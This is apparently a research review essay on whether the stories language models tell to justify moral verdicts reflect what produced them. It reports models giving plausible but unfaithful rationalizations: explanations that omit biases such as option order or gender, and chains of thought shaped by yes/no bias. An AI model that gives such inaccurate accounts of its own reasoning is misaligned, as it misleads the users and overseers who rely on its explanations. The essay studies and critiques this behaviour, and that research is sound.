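# Whether the Stories AI Systems Tell to Justify Moral Verdicts Reflect How They Reached Them

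## What it means for a moral explanation to be faithful

People ask moral questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs that continue text. The reply usually contains a verdict, such as "wrong", "not at fault" or "save group A", and a narrative justification, which supports the verdict by telling the case as a story with agents, motives, consequences and often a lesson. Researchers have begun to test whether these justifications describe what produced the verdicts.

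A model's explanation of a moral verdict may not reflect how it reached that verdict, as an invented case shows. Dana promised to help a friend move house on Saturday but cancelled the night before, because her brother was in town for one day and wanted to see her. A user describes this to a model and offers two options, "wrong" and "not wrong", in that order. The model answers "wrong" and explains that the friend had planned the weekend around Dana's promise, that Dana put her own wishes first, and that betrayed trust takes a long time to repair. When the user sends the same case with the options swapped, the model answers "not wrong". Over many repetitions, it answers "wrong" about seven times in ten when that option is listed first and about three times in ten when it is listed second.

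The two prompts differ only in the order of the options, so that order must be part of the process behind the verdict (everything the model computes between receiving the prompt and giving its answer). The story about trust leaves it out. It is still unclear whether trust played any part. The friend's ruined plans may have brought the model close to an even split, and the order of the options may then have decided the verdict. To find out, a researcher would have to delete the friend's plans from the prompt and see whether the verdict changed.

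Real models behave somewhat like this. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten leading models, in 23 configurations, on twenty moral dilemmas. In every configuration, some feature of the answer format, such as the order of the options or the word "yes", biased the verdicts. The bias was strongest on dilemmas where the model was almost evenly split between answers. Human moral judgments also shift with the order of presentation, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether the effect is larger in models.

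### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. In Dana's case, the probability of "wrong" at the moment of answering is about 0.7 with one order and 0.3 with the other. Because the draw is random, a single reversal could be luck, and only repeated runs can show whether the order has a real effect.

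Each token depends on the text before it and on nothing after it. If the model gives its verdict and then tells its story, the story did not exist when the verdict came out, so no wording of the story could have changed that verdict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two possible orders as formulas. With x for the prompt, y for the verdict, z for the explanation and "~" for "drawn from", a model that answers and then explains follows

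y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

and a model that explains and then answers follows

z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z).

The explanation z helps to set the probabilities of the verdict only when the model explains before it answers.

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A post-hoc explanation is one that it writes afterward. Only the chain of thought could have influenced the answer, but a model might weigh a question at length and then give the answer it would have given anyway. A post-hoc explanation can still be accurate, just as a person can correctly report why she left a party the night before.

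There are reasons to doubt that a model's moral explanations are often faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any separate information about how it reached that answer. This conclusion seems slightly premature, because most current models reuse intermediate results from earlier tokens when they compute later ones. Some trace of the verdict's computation therefore remains available, and experiments are needed to determine whether the explanation draws on it. They also warn that asking for an explanation can change the answer, which is harder to dismiss. A model may therefore reach a verdict differently when it is asked for reasons than when it is not, and findings about one case may not apply to the other.

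### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source for this distinction, although both terms were in use before it. Its example is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to look further and acts on it, with legal consequences.

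Readers therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by how good it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with correct answers fails too, since a faithful account of a mistaken answer ought to contain the mistake. Usefulness is also a poor guide. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany right answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

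In Dana's case a faithful explanation might run: "The case was close, and you listed 'wrong' first." As moral reasoning that is hopeless. The story of betrayed trust is far more plausible, and if the order of the options did the deciding, the story is a rationalization, a justification fitted to a verdict that was reached on other grounds. People rationalize as well. (Herrewijnen and colleagues use "rationalization" in a neutral sense, for a model's general ability to generate justifications, which is common in language-processing research and can confuse.)

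A rationalization can come before the answer as well as after it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models wrote logically contradictory chains of thought on ordinary prompts because of an underlying bias towards yes or towards no. The bias shaped both the chain of thought and the answer that followed it.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the model computed, so Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations on average helped other models predict what the explaining model would do, although about 7% of those from the leading models misled every predictor.

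### Three ways to fail

An explanation can name a factor that had no effect on the verdict, omit a factor that affected it, or list the right factors but give them the wrong weight.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) define soundness and completeness exactly in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They list the concepts in a question and identify which ones the explanation cites as influences on the answer. The explanation is sound if every cited concept has a causal effect on the answer, and complete if no other concept does. Their illustration comes from earlier work by Matton and colleagues (2025) on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Asked to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time over 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred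 the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never mentioned gender.

The model's story about Dana is incomplete in the same way, because it omits the order of the options. It is also unsound if deleting the friend's plans would not change the probabilities. But the definition covers only the concepts on the list, so someone who listed only the facts of Dana's weekend would find nothing missing from the story.

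Checking whether an explanation gives a factor the wrong weight requires numbers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, have a model report a weight between 0 and 1 for each factor in a question. They then replace the factors one at a time and define a factor's influence as the probability that the answer changes. In their made-up example, a manager must choose between a punctual White man with three years' experience and a Black woman who arrives five minutes late and has five years' experience, and the model picks the man.

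| Factor | Reported weight | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 |
| Years of experience | 0.0 | 0 |
| Wording ("more likely to be hired") | 0.3 | 1 |

The report gives lateness a large weight, though lateness had no effect on the verdict. It gives the wording of the question less than a third of its actual influence. Zhang and colleagues score such reports by squaring the gap between each factor's reported and actual influence, averaging the squares and subtracting the average from 1. This report scores 0.8 out of a possible 1, so a single faithfulness score can look respectable even when the account is badly wrong about two of its five factors.

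The weight given to each consideration is especially important in moral cases, because two people can agree on every fact about Dana and disagree only about how much a promise counts against a brother's visit. An explanation that correctly lists both considerations but misstates their relative weight misdescribes the moral position behind the verdict.

### Right verdict, good justification, real cause

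A reader of the model's reply about Dana can ask whether the verdict is right, whether the justification is good, and whether the justification caused the verdict. People often treat these as one question, but any combination of answers is possible.

Philosophers draw a closely parallel distinction for human action, between normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, and motivating reasons, for which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor might do so because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Even if the policy were right and the public case for it sound, that case would not be why she introduced it. The distinction can apply to a language model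 even if models have no motives, provided that some features of the prompt affected the verdict and others did not.

A faithful explanation can also be a terrible justification. For example, a model might judge Dana more harshly than it would judge a man, and include that bias in its explanation.

Most existing evaluations deal only with the verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) criticizes tests of moral competence for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares reasons as well. A person and a model may both call an act wrong, the person because it breached trust and the model because it was disrespectful. On the paper's 500 moral questions, three leading models matched the majority of human annotators about 88% of the time but cited a noticeably different mix of moral grounds.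 Machidon and colleagues caution that the stated grounds are not evidence of what caused the models' outputs. A model could cite exactly the same grounds as people and still have chosen its answer based on the order of the options.

### Why every test uses a stand-in

Nobody can directly look up what caused a model's verdict. If a model's internal numbers are public, researchers can record every step of its computation, but the record is billions of arithmetic operations, none of which has a label such as "broken promise" or "option order". Outsiders cannot record even that for most commercial models. So, as Sun notes, researchers measure a proxy, something observable that should accompany faithfulness if certain assumptions hold.

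Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions in the faithfulness tests of their day. The first is that two models that make the same predictions use the same reasoning. The second is that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs is reasoning similarly. The third is that the parts of an input contribute to the answer independently of each other. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of these assumptions suits language models. The same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model can also still classify the sentiment of a text after someone removes every word that expresses sentiment, presumably by falling back on what it learned in training.

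These objections apply to Dana's case. If a researcher deletes the friend's plans and the verdict changes, the cause may be the missing plans or the edit itself, so the researcher also needs a control edit with no moral content. Changing one factor at a time also assumes that the factors act independently. Suppose Dana had made her promise in writing and had also taken money for petrol, and either fact alone would be enough for "wrong". Removing either one would leave the verdict unchanged, so the test would show no effect from either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. Their estimates are also noisy at small sample sizes. With their default of three replacements per factor, the estimate for a factor whose true influence is 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.29.

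Still, proxies are better for showing that an explanation is unfaithful than for showing that it is faithful. If changing a feature that Dana's story omits reliably reverses the verdict, the story is incomplete. But however many changes leave the verdict the same, a feature that hasn't been tested might still affect it, so these tests can't prove that the story includes everything that mattered.

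Researchers use five main kinds of test:

- They change one feature of the case or its presentation and observe whether the verdict changes, which is a counterfactual test.
- They plant a cue, a sentence or example that pushes the model towards one answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it.
- They edit, shorten or corrupt the chain of thought and see whether the verdict follows.
- They compare the principles a model states with the choices it makes in concrete cases.
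- They examine the model's internal activity, either with a probe (a simple classifier that they train to read a piece of information from it) or by steering (adding a chosen direction to that activity and watching how the output changes).

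## How a model is asked to justify a verdict with a story

To get a moral explanation from a model, some researchers ask for a verdict and a reason and leave the rest to the model. Others take it through a fixed series of questions, and a few ask it to interpret or invent stories without giving a verdict. The method determines whether the text comes before the verdict and so could have influenced it. It also determines whether the text makes any claim that researchers could later test for faithfulness.

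### What makes an explanation a narrative

A list of facts about Dana might be: "Dana promised to help. Dana cancelled. The friend moved on Saturday." A narrative connects them: "The friend had planned her weekend around Dana's promise, so the late call left her to move alone." Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, identify four properties of narrative explanations: a continuous structure with a beginning, middle and end; explicit causes and effects; fluent prose without the repeated phrasing of a list; and a varied vocabulary with plenty of verbs.

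Cedro and Martens study conventional prediction software rather than moral verdicts. In their running example, a 22-year-old tenant asks for a loan of 3,632 euros, and the software rates her as a good credit risk. One explanation of the rating lists each feature with its measured influence. The other is a story in which the size of the loan first counts against her, and her age and other details then outweigh it.

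They propose seven metrics to tell such texts apart, all of which use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 15 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had 15 equally likely candidates. One metric shuffles the sentences and records how much the perplexity rises, since order should matter more in a story than in a list. Five others start from how quickly a text becomes predictable. Cedro and Martens compute the perplexity of the first sentence, then of the first two, and so on, and fit the curve

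y(x) = A · r^x + C

where y(x) is the perplexity of the first x sentences, C is the level at which it settles, and A is the part that context removes. A small r means a quick fall. Because repetition also makes a text predictable, they divide r by the square of a ratio that should be higher in narratives.

In the table, P is perplexity and the other letters are ratios: D for distinct two-word sequences, K for connectives, E for causal phrases such as "as a result", T for distinct words and V for verbs. Higher scores on P and T indicate more narrative text, as do lower scores on the other four.

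| Property | Metric | Formula | Narrative | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous structure | Continuous Structure Rate | (P shuffled − P) / P | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Continuous structure | Diversity-adjusted rate | r / D² | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Continuous structure | Connectives-adjusted rate | r / K² | 16.55 | 25.10 |
| Cause and effect | Cause-effect-adjusted rate | r / E² | 222.57 | undefined (E = 0) |
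| Fluency | Fluency-Diversity Rate | D² / ln P | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Lexical diversity | Type-token-adjusted rate | r / T² | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Lexical diversity | Verb-adjusted rate | r / V² | 13.87 | 17.58 |

The narrative scores better than the list on every line, but not because of r, which is 0.15 for the narrative and 0.13 for the list and so slightly favours the list. The narrative's lead on five of the metrics comes entirely from word counts. Cedro and Martens show that such counts are weak evidence. They wrote a passage of tautologies ("the outcome is what it is") that beats the genuine narrative on distinct word pairs, connectives and verbs. By their figures, it would also score 0.31 for fluency, the same as the narrative.

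Their main comparison covered seven ways of generating explanations on six datasets. The metrics separated fill-in templates from connected prose fairly well, but the cause-effect metric showed no significant difference between any two methods. That metric also counts causal phrases, so it detects that a text claims a cause, whether or not the claim is true. The study did not include a large-scale check against human readers.

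In the loan example, the causes given are those of the software's rating. In a story about Dana, however, "so the late call left her to move alone" gives the cause of the friend's trouble, not of the model's verdict. Cedro and Martens quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that a story explains an event only if it includes things causally relevant to that event. A moral story can meet this standard for the harm it describes without meeting it for the verdict. Readers can easily miss the difference, since the word "because" is used for both kinds of explanation.

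### The shape of a moral story

Moral stories tend to have a wrongdoer and a victim, a motive, a turning point, a consequence and a lesson. Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Story Morals*, use several of these elements as questions, asking a model to name a story's protagonist and antagonist and to say whether the protagonist is a hero, a villain or a victim. Dana's case can fill the same places for either verdict:

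| Element | Story for "wrong" | Story for "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer | Dana, who breaks her word | Nobody, since two loyalties collide |
| Victim | The friend, left to move alone | Dana, who has to disappoint someone |
| Motive | She prefers a pleasant day | She rarely sees her brother |
| Turning point | The call on Friday night | The news that he has only one day |
| Consequence | The friend's plans collapse | The friend has a night to find other help |
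| Lesson | People build plans on promises | A promise can give way to a rare chance |

Each column fits the facts of the case but also adds details that aren't in it, such as the friend moving alone or Dana rarely seeing her brother.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model of juror decisions to explain why such stories are convincing. Jurors hear evidence in fragments, witness by witness. According to the model, they assemble the fragments into a story and fill the gaps with what they know about how people behave. The judge then tells them which verdicts are available, and they pick the one that best matches their story.

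A juror's confidence depends on the story's coverage (how much of the evidence it accounts for) and its coherence. A coherent story contains no contradictions, fits what the juror believes about the world and has no missing parts. Confidence drops if a rival story does about as well. In an experiment that Pennington and Hastie published in 1988, mock jurors read evidence from a murder trial. When the prosecution's evidence came in story order and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% voted to convict. When the researchers reversed the arrangement, 31% voted to convict.

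Someone who reads a model's account of Dana's weekend is in a similar position. The reader checks the account against the facts of the case. The order of the answer options isn't one of those facts, so leaving it out doesn't reduce the story's coverage. The reader also sees only one story, so no rival lowers their confidence in it, even though the model could have written the one in the other column of the table just as smoothly.

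In the story model, the story also causes the verdict, because jurors build the story first and draw the verdict from it. We cannot assume the same of a language model, which may have given its verdict before it wrote any of the story.

### Asking for reasons freely

The simplest method is to describe a case, ask for a verdict and ask why. The model returns a label and a free-form paragraph. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) includes an early check of such paragraphs. Its 148 short cases are about breaking a rule: jumping a queue, interfering with someone's property, or "cannonballing" into a pool at a summer camp. Dozens of people judged each case. For example, about 88% of respondents would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, while 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours go to the front of the line.

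Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, for verdicts and explanations, then examined the explanations by hand. Every explanation supported its verdict. About 7% got the facts wrong; one treated a girl who cut the line to say thank you as disrespectful. The explanations omitted 39% of the people the decision affected. In 79% of cases, they quoted the rule but left out the circumstances that might justify an exception.

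The perfect match between explanation and verdict is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that invents a reason for whatever it has just said would match just as well. The explanations that quote the rule are bad by ordinary standards, but they may have described InstructGPT's behavior fairly accurately. Its verdicts were almost mechanical too, and about 98.5% of its errors were forbidding something that most people would permit. A richer story about the people in the queue would then have been more plausible but less faithful.

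### Fixed questions with the verdict last

Jin and colleagues then designed a prompt, MoralCoT, that controls the content of the reasoning. It draws on contractualism, the view that moral decisions should rest on what the people affected could agree to. In this view, someone deciding whether to break a rule should ask what the rule is for, whether breaking it is compatible with that purpose, and what else is at stake.

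The program sends the model the case and the first question, and the model gives a short answer. Each later prompt repeats the case and the earlier questions and answers, then adds the next question. The last question is whether, taking all these answers into account, it is OK for that person to break the rule. The model replies yes or no, and its earlier answers can influence this verdict because they are in the prompt.

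MoralCoT improved the verdicts, scoring 64.5 on F1, which here reflects performance on both permitted and forbidden cases, against 53.9 for InstructGPT with a direct question and 49.4 for random guessing. The share of errors that were too strict fell from 98.5% to 67%. Accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%, and a program that always forbids would have scored 60.8%. The model's probabilities came no closer to the shares of people who said yes, and on one of the two measures they fit worse.

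The improvement probably did not come from the intended reasoning. Jin and colleagues checked the intermediate answers and found that InstructGPT did worst at judging whether an act fits the purpose of the rule, the central step in the theory. Its F1 score on that step was 36.6, below the 41.5 for random guessing. The extra questions may only have reduced the model's tendency to answer no.

### Steps labelled with a theory

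In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) extended this approach to twelve openly available models from 2023 to 2025 and four datasets, one of which contains the same 148 cases. They compared a prompt that asks only for a label with three that ask for reasoning first. The first of these three doesn't prescribe a structure for the reasoning. The second pairs a value system with an ethical theory, so the output has a step for each and then a decision. The third, which they call first-principles reasoning, has the model set out the facts, state which values conflict, name the factors with the most and least influence, and then decide.

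To choose the pair, they tried four value systems with eight ethical theories on two models. The winning pair combined the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten universal values with care ethics, which emphasizes empathy and duties within relationships. It averaged 62.7% accuracy, against 62.3% for moral foundations theory with duty-based ethics. Both figures had standard deviations of 6 to 7 points, so the difference gives little reason to prefer one pair over the other.

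Across all twelve models, the estimated gain in accuracy over asking for the label alone was 3.6 percentage points for free reasoning, 3.7 for reasoning with Schwartz's values and care ethics, and 7.3 for first-principles reasoning. Naming a value system and a theory added almost nothing to free reasoning.

The sample outputs suggest a reason. In five of the six cases that Chakraborty and colleagues print to compare the prompts, the model argues from another theory, such as utilitarianism or a duty to tell the truth, in the step that should apply care ethics. Because a step's label is a request to the model, it is not evidence of what the step contains, let alone of what decided the verdict. The samples are also unreliable because, according to the caption to one pair, the structured prompts led to wrong answers, but the outputs shown all choose the option marked as correct.

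Several of these cases come from a dataset in which the model also receives a self-description of the person whose choice it should match. One person manages a bakery, and the dilemma is whether a scientist should publish a cure at once or first find a corporate partner. The model's value step begins, "As the manager of a bakery, I prioritize reliability and responsibility." This line shows how readily a model can turn any detail in the prompt into a motive. The correct answer was to find a partner, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the bakery had any effect, which could be tested by sending the same dilemma with a different occupation.

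The first-principles prompt has a clear advantage because it elicits claims about how much each consideration influenced the verdict. In a case where a doctor has one organ to give to either a child or a scientist, the model wrote that the benefit of the scientist's research influenced it most and the emotional appeal of the child least. A researcher could test this claim by removing each consideration from the case and comparing the effects on the verdict. Chakraborty and colleagues scored the verdicts against human labels, which doesn't test it.

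They also trained a small model to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts of two larger ones, and its accuracy rose. Such a model learns to write justifications and reach verdicts from the same examples, and it could learn to do both well without its justifications producing its verdicts.

### Drawing a lesson from a story, or writing one

Hobson and colleagues reverse the usual direction. They give the model a finished story and ask for its moral, a general lesson that the narrator wants to convey. Their sequence of nine prompts asks GPT-4 (in a version from January 2024) for:

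- a summary
- the protagonist
- whether the protagonist is a hero, a villain or a victim
- the antagonist
- the central topic
- how positive the story is, from 1 to 5
- the moral in one sentence
- the moral as a phrase ending in "is good behavior"
- the moral as a phrase ending in "is bad behavior"

The study used 144 texts, including folktales, film summaries, personal Reddit posts and political news. Crowd workers saw one moral from GPT-4 and two from student readers, and chose the most applicable. Most workers chose GPT-4's moral in 68% of cases, about twice the rate expected from random choice, although agreement among the workers was hardly better than chance. GPT-4's morals were also closer in meaning to the students' morals than the students' morals were to each other, partly because GPT-4 tended to fit more than one theme into a sentence.

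A comparison with readers in many countries found something similar. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, took 14 novel summaries, one from each of 14 pairings of language and country, translated each into all the languages and collected 588 morals from human readers. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, models of 2024 and 2025, were more similar to the human morals than two readers from the same place were to each other. The models' lessons also varied less from language to language. Wu and Piper suggest that large models approximate the centre of the human range. (The cultural differences among the human readers were themselves small: two morals in the same language were only slightly more alike than two in different languages.)

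A lesson close to what most people would say is very likely to sound right, so it reveals little about a particular verdict. "People build plans on promises" would suit thousands of cases. Hobson and colleagues point out that *The Tortoise and the Hare* and *The Karate Kid* can teach the same lesson through different events, so readers cannot tell from a lesson which events mattered.

In *Tales of Morality*, Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues (2025) had people and models write whole stories about images that human annotators had labelled for moral content. The people's stories drew on a balanced range of moral concerns, while the models' stories relied heavily on Care, the concern with harm and compassion in moral foundations theory, and often lacked an emotional resolution. Guiding the models towards particular moral content did not remove these tendencies.

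This result is a useful baseline, although it doesn't involve a verdict either. If models bring harm and compassion into stories regardless of the material, a justification that dwells on the hurt feelings of Dana's friend may reflect that habit. It is then weaker evidence that those feelings influenced the verdict than it would be from a writer without the habit.

### Asking about fiction that has no answer

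*Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) is the most ambitious use of stories, in which Flynn claims to measure the gap between performed and authentic moral reasoning. Flynn argues that models have seen so many standard dilemmas that they can produce a suitable response by recognizing the type of dilemma. Fiction without a correct answer should prevent this.

His two scenarios come from his own series of science-fiction novels. One is about Tess, a robot child whose family is too poor to repair her injured hand. The other is about the Aeons, a robot army built in Hell and designed to be without hope. Each system read both scenarios and answered four questions on each, including "Are you an Aeon?" Seven of the 13 systems were commercial products, which his results identify only by product name. The other six were models he ran locally or through a programming interface.

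The answers received 0 to 3 points on each of four dimensions, for a maximum of 12:

- whether the answer leaves a moral tension unresolved
- how closely it engages with the details of the story
- how well it reflects on the system's own nature and on the limits of its self-knowledge
- whether it reasons within the story's theological framework

Claude, Anthropic's model, was the main judge of these answers and also one of the systems judged. It was the only one to score 12. Grok and GPT-OSS-120B scored 11, ChatGPT 9, Gemini 4 and the smallest Mistral model about 3. Flynn acknowledges Claude's dual role and replaced it as judge with Gemini Pro and Copilot Pro for one supplementary question. However, the answers they judged included Gemini's and Copilot's.

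Flynn reports that these two judges ranked the systems identically, with a correlation of 1.00, but his own figures give a rank correlation of about 0.86 for six systems. Gemini Pro gave three systems 9 points each and two others 6 each, while Copilot Pro separated some of the systems that Gemini Pro had tied. The judges still agreed considerably on the order, but they disagreed about whether the answers showed any self-reflection. Gemini Pro gave every answer 0 for this quality, and Copilot Pro gave scores from 1 to 3.

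Flynn's main evidence that the scale measures more than performance is a repeat test. He told four of the models that he was evaluating their moral depth, and their scores didn't change on any dimension. If the models had been performing, he argues, they would have performed better once they knew. But a model with a settled way of writing would also get the same score twice, and a scale with four levels can miss real changes. Flynn notes that one model's answer to a key question became less sophisticated and that another's answers were partly incomplete, yet neither model's score fell. A harder test would give the models the scoring criteria and ask them to write to meet them. If their scores jumped, the scale would be measuring a style that models can adopt on request.

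The scale's basic limitation is that it scores only text. Even a question with no correct answer can have a recognizable way of answering it well, which is to admit the tension, mention the details, and express uncertainty about oneself. GPT-OSS-120B, which had scored 11, fell to about 2 on the supplementary question when its working notes appeared in its reply. Flynn takes this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but a failure to separate the notes from the reply would produce the same low score.

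Even if the scale worked perfectly, it would measure only the quality of the written reasoning. It gives higher scores to answers that leave the matter unsettled, so many of the top-scoring answers contain no verdict whose causes could be explained.

### Which methods can bear on the process

Flynn's questions, the extracted lessons and the invented stories show what a model can write and tends to write, but they can't show how it reaches a verdict, because each either has no verdict or has one that doesn't affect the score.

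A free-form explanation is no better by itself, but a counterfactual test can check its claims about the verdict it accompanies.

Fixed questions and labelled steps give the researcher more to test if the verdict comes last. The researcher can keep Dana's case the same and change one of the model's own answers, for example from "the friend was relying on Dana" to "the friend had plenty of other help". If such changes never alter the verdict, the steps probably play no part in producing it. The prompt that asks for the most and least influential factors is especially useful because it makes the model give a ranking that can turn out to be false.

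The extra control has a drawback, because MoralCoT's questions changed the process they might have helped to reveal. With those questions, a model that had forbidden nearly everything made many exceptions.

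## How the telling of a case changes the verdict

Dana might tell a model her story herself or leave it to a neutral narrator. She might mention that her friends all took her side. She might ask for a one-word verdict or just for advice. None of these choices changes what happened that Friday night, but if one of them changes the verdict, a complete explanation of the verdict would have to include that effect.

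*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. It uses 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The four models, all from 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model chose one of five verdicts (the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information) and explained its choice in one paragraph.

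### Keeping the facts fixed

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote every post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits that deleted a background sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Two were what van Nuenen and Sachdeva call point-of-view shifts. One retold the post in the third person, about "the main person", and the other kept the first person but removed all traces of Reddit and ended with "Am I at fault?" The remaining six added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The four models gave 129,156 judgments on the rewritten posts.

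Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, but they largely disagreed about which ones contained unintended changes. One found such changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that only one text was in both sets.

A verdict can also change by chance, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times and took the most common verdict as the reference. Their noise level is the share of posts on which the three runs did not all agree.

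| Share of verdicts that changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| After point-of-view shifts | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| After persuasive remarks | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| With no change (three runs not unanimous) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the surface edits as harmless because the 7.5% flip rate falls within the 4–13% rate at which the models disagree with themselves. This comparison slightly favors their conclusion, because the last row counts posts on which any of three runs differed from the others, while a flip means that a single new run differed from the majority verdict, which happens less often by chance. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, chance alone would produce flips at one third to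 two thirds of the rate in the last row. By this estimate, surface edits had a small effect of their own in every model except perhaps DeepSeek V3.

The point-of-view rewrites changed 24.3% of verdicts, far more than expected by chance. The third-person versions changed 27.3%, and the first-person versions changed 21.3% even though they keep the original point of view. Both remove the forum's language. The instructions also change, so the model chooses between labels such as "at fault" and "not at fault" instead of "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole". Most of the effect may therefore come from dropping the forum's conventions rather than from changing the point of view, with the third person adding another six points. The changed verdicts tended to move from blaming one side towards blaming everyone or no one.

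Persuasive remarks are harder to judge because some of them are evidence. A narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" has told the model something relevant about the conflict. The remark with the largest effect reported other people's disapproval, and it raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. When narrators declared their own innocence, the share of verdicts against them rose by 1.9 points.

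Across all eleven rewrites, 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The other 42% only moved blame around, for example from the narrator alone to everyone.

### Which cases flip

Flips were most common where the model was already unsure. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts 15 times each and computed the normalized entropy of the verdicts,

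NE = −(1 / log K) · Σ p_k log p_k

where K is the number of possible verdicts (five) and p_k is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A model that called Dana wrong 70% of the time and not wrong 30% of the time would score about 0.38. At a score of 0.05, the fitted curves predict a 15–25% chance of a flip, depending on the model. At 0.4 they predict 35–55%.

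The paper reports the correlation between this score and the flip rate as 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract but 0.23 to 0.49 in the body. The lower range is the better one to use because the paper describes the method only for that range. Uncertainty is computed from runs 2 to 15 and flips are measured against run 1, so the same run cannot inflate both.

"No one at fault" also has two reported flip rates, 30.2% and 54.0%. The higher one comes from a set of four, along with 50.6% for "everyone", 29.8% for the narrator and 8.9% for the other party. These four cannot all be averages over the eleven rewrites. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of their original verdicts and very rarely asked for more information, so the four rates would produce an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the reported rate is 12.4%. The 30.2% figure is more consistent with that overall rate, but the discrepancy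 remains unexplained. By either figure, "no one at fault" was the verdict most likely to flip.

### Changing the instructions and leaving the story alone

In a second experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the instructions. They used a sample of 1,200 texts, split equally among GPT-4.1's four main verdicts. The flip rates given here come from the 100 original posts in that sample.

When the models had to explain before giving a verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed, but this alone is not evidence that the explanations influenced the verdicts. Another variation moved the instructions into the system message, a separate message that sets a model's task before the user's text arrives. It changed 22.5% of verdicts, even though the models still gave the verdict first, so the explanation could not have influenced it.

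The third variation removed the instructions, so the model received only the post and could reply in any form. GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the replies into the five verdicts. The verdict differed from the one given under the original instructions in 55.0% of cases. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and the replies tended to offer sympathy and practical advice.

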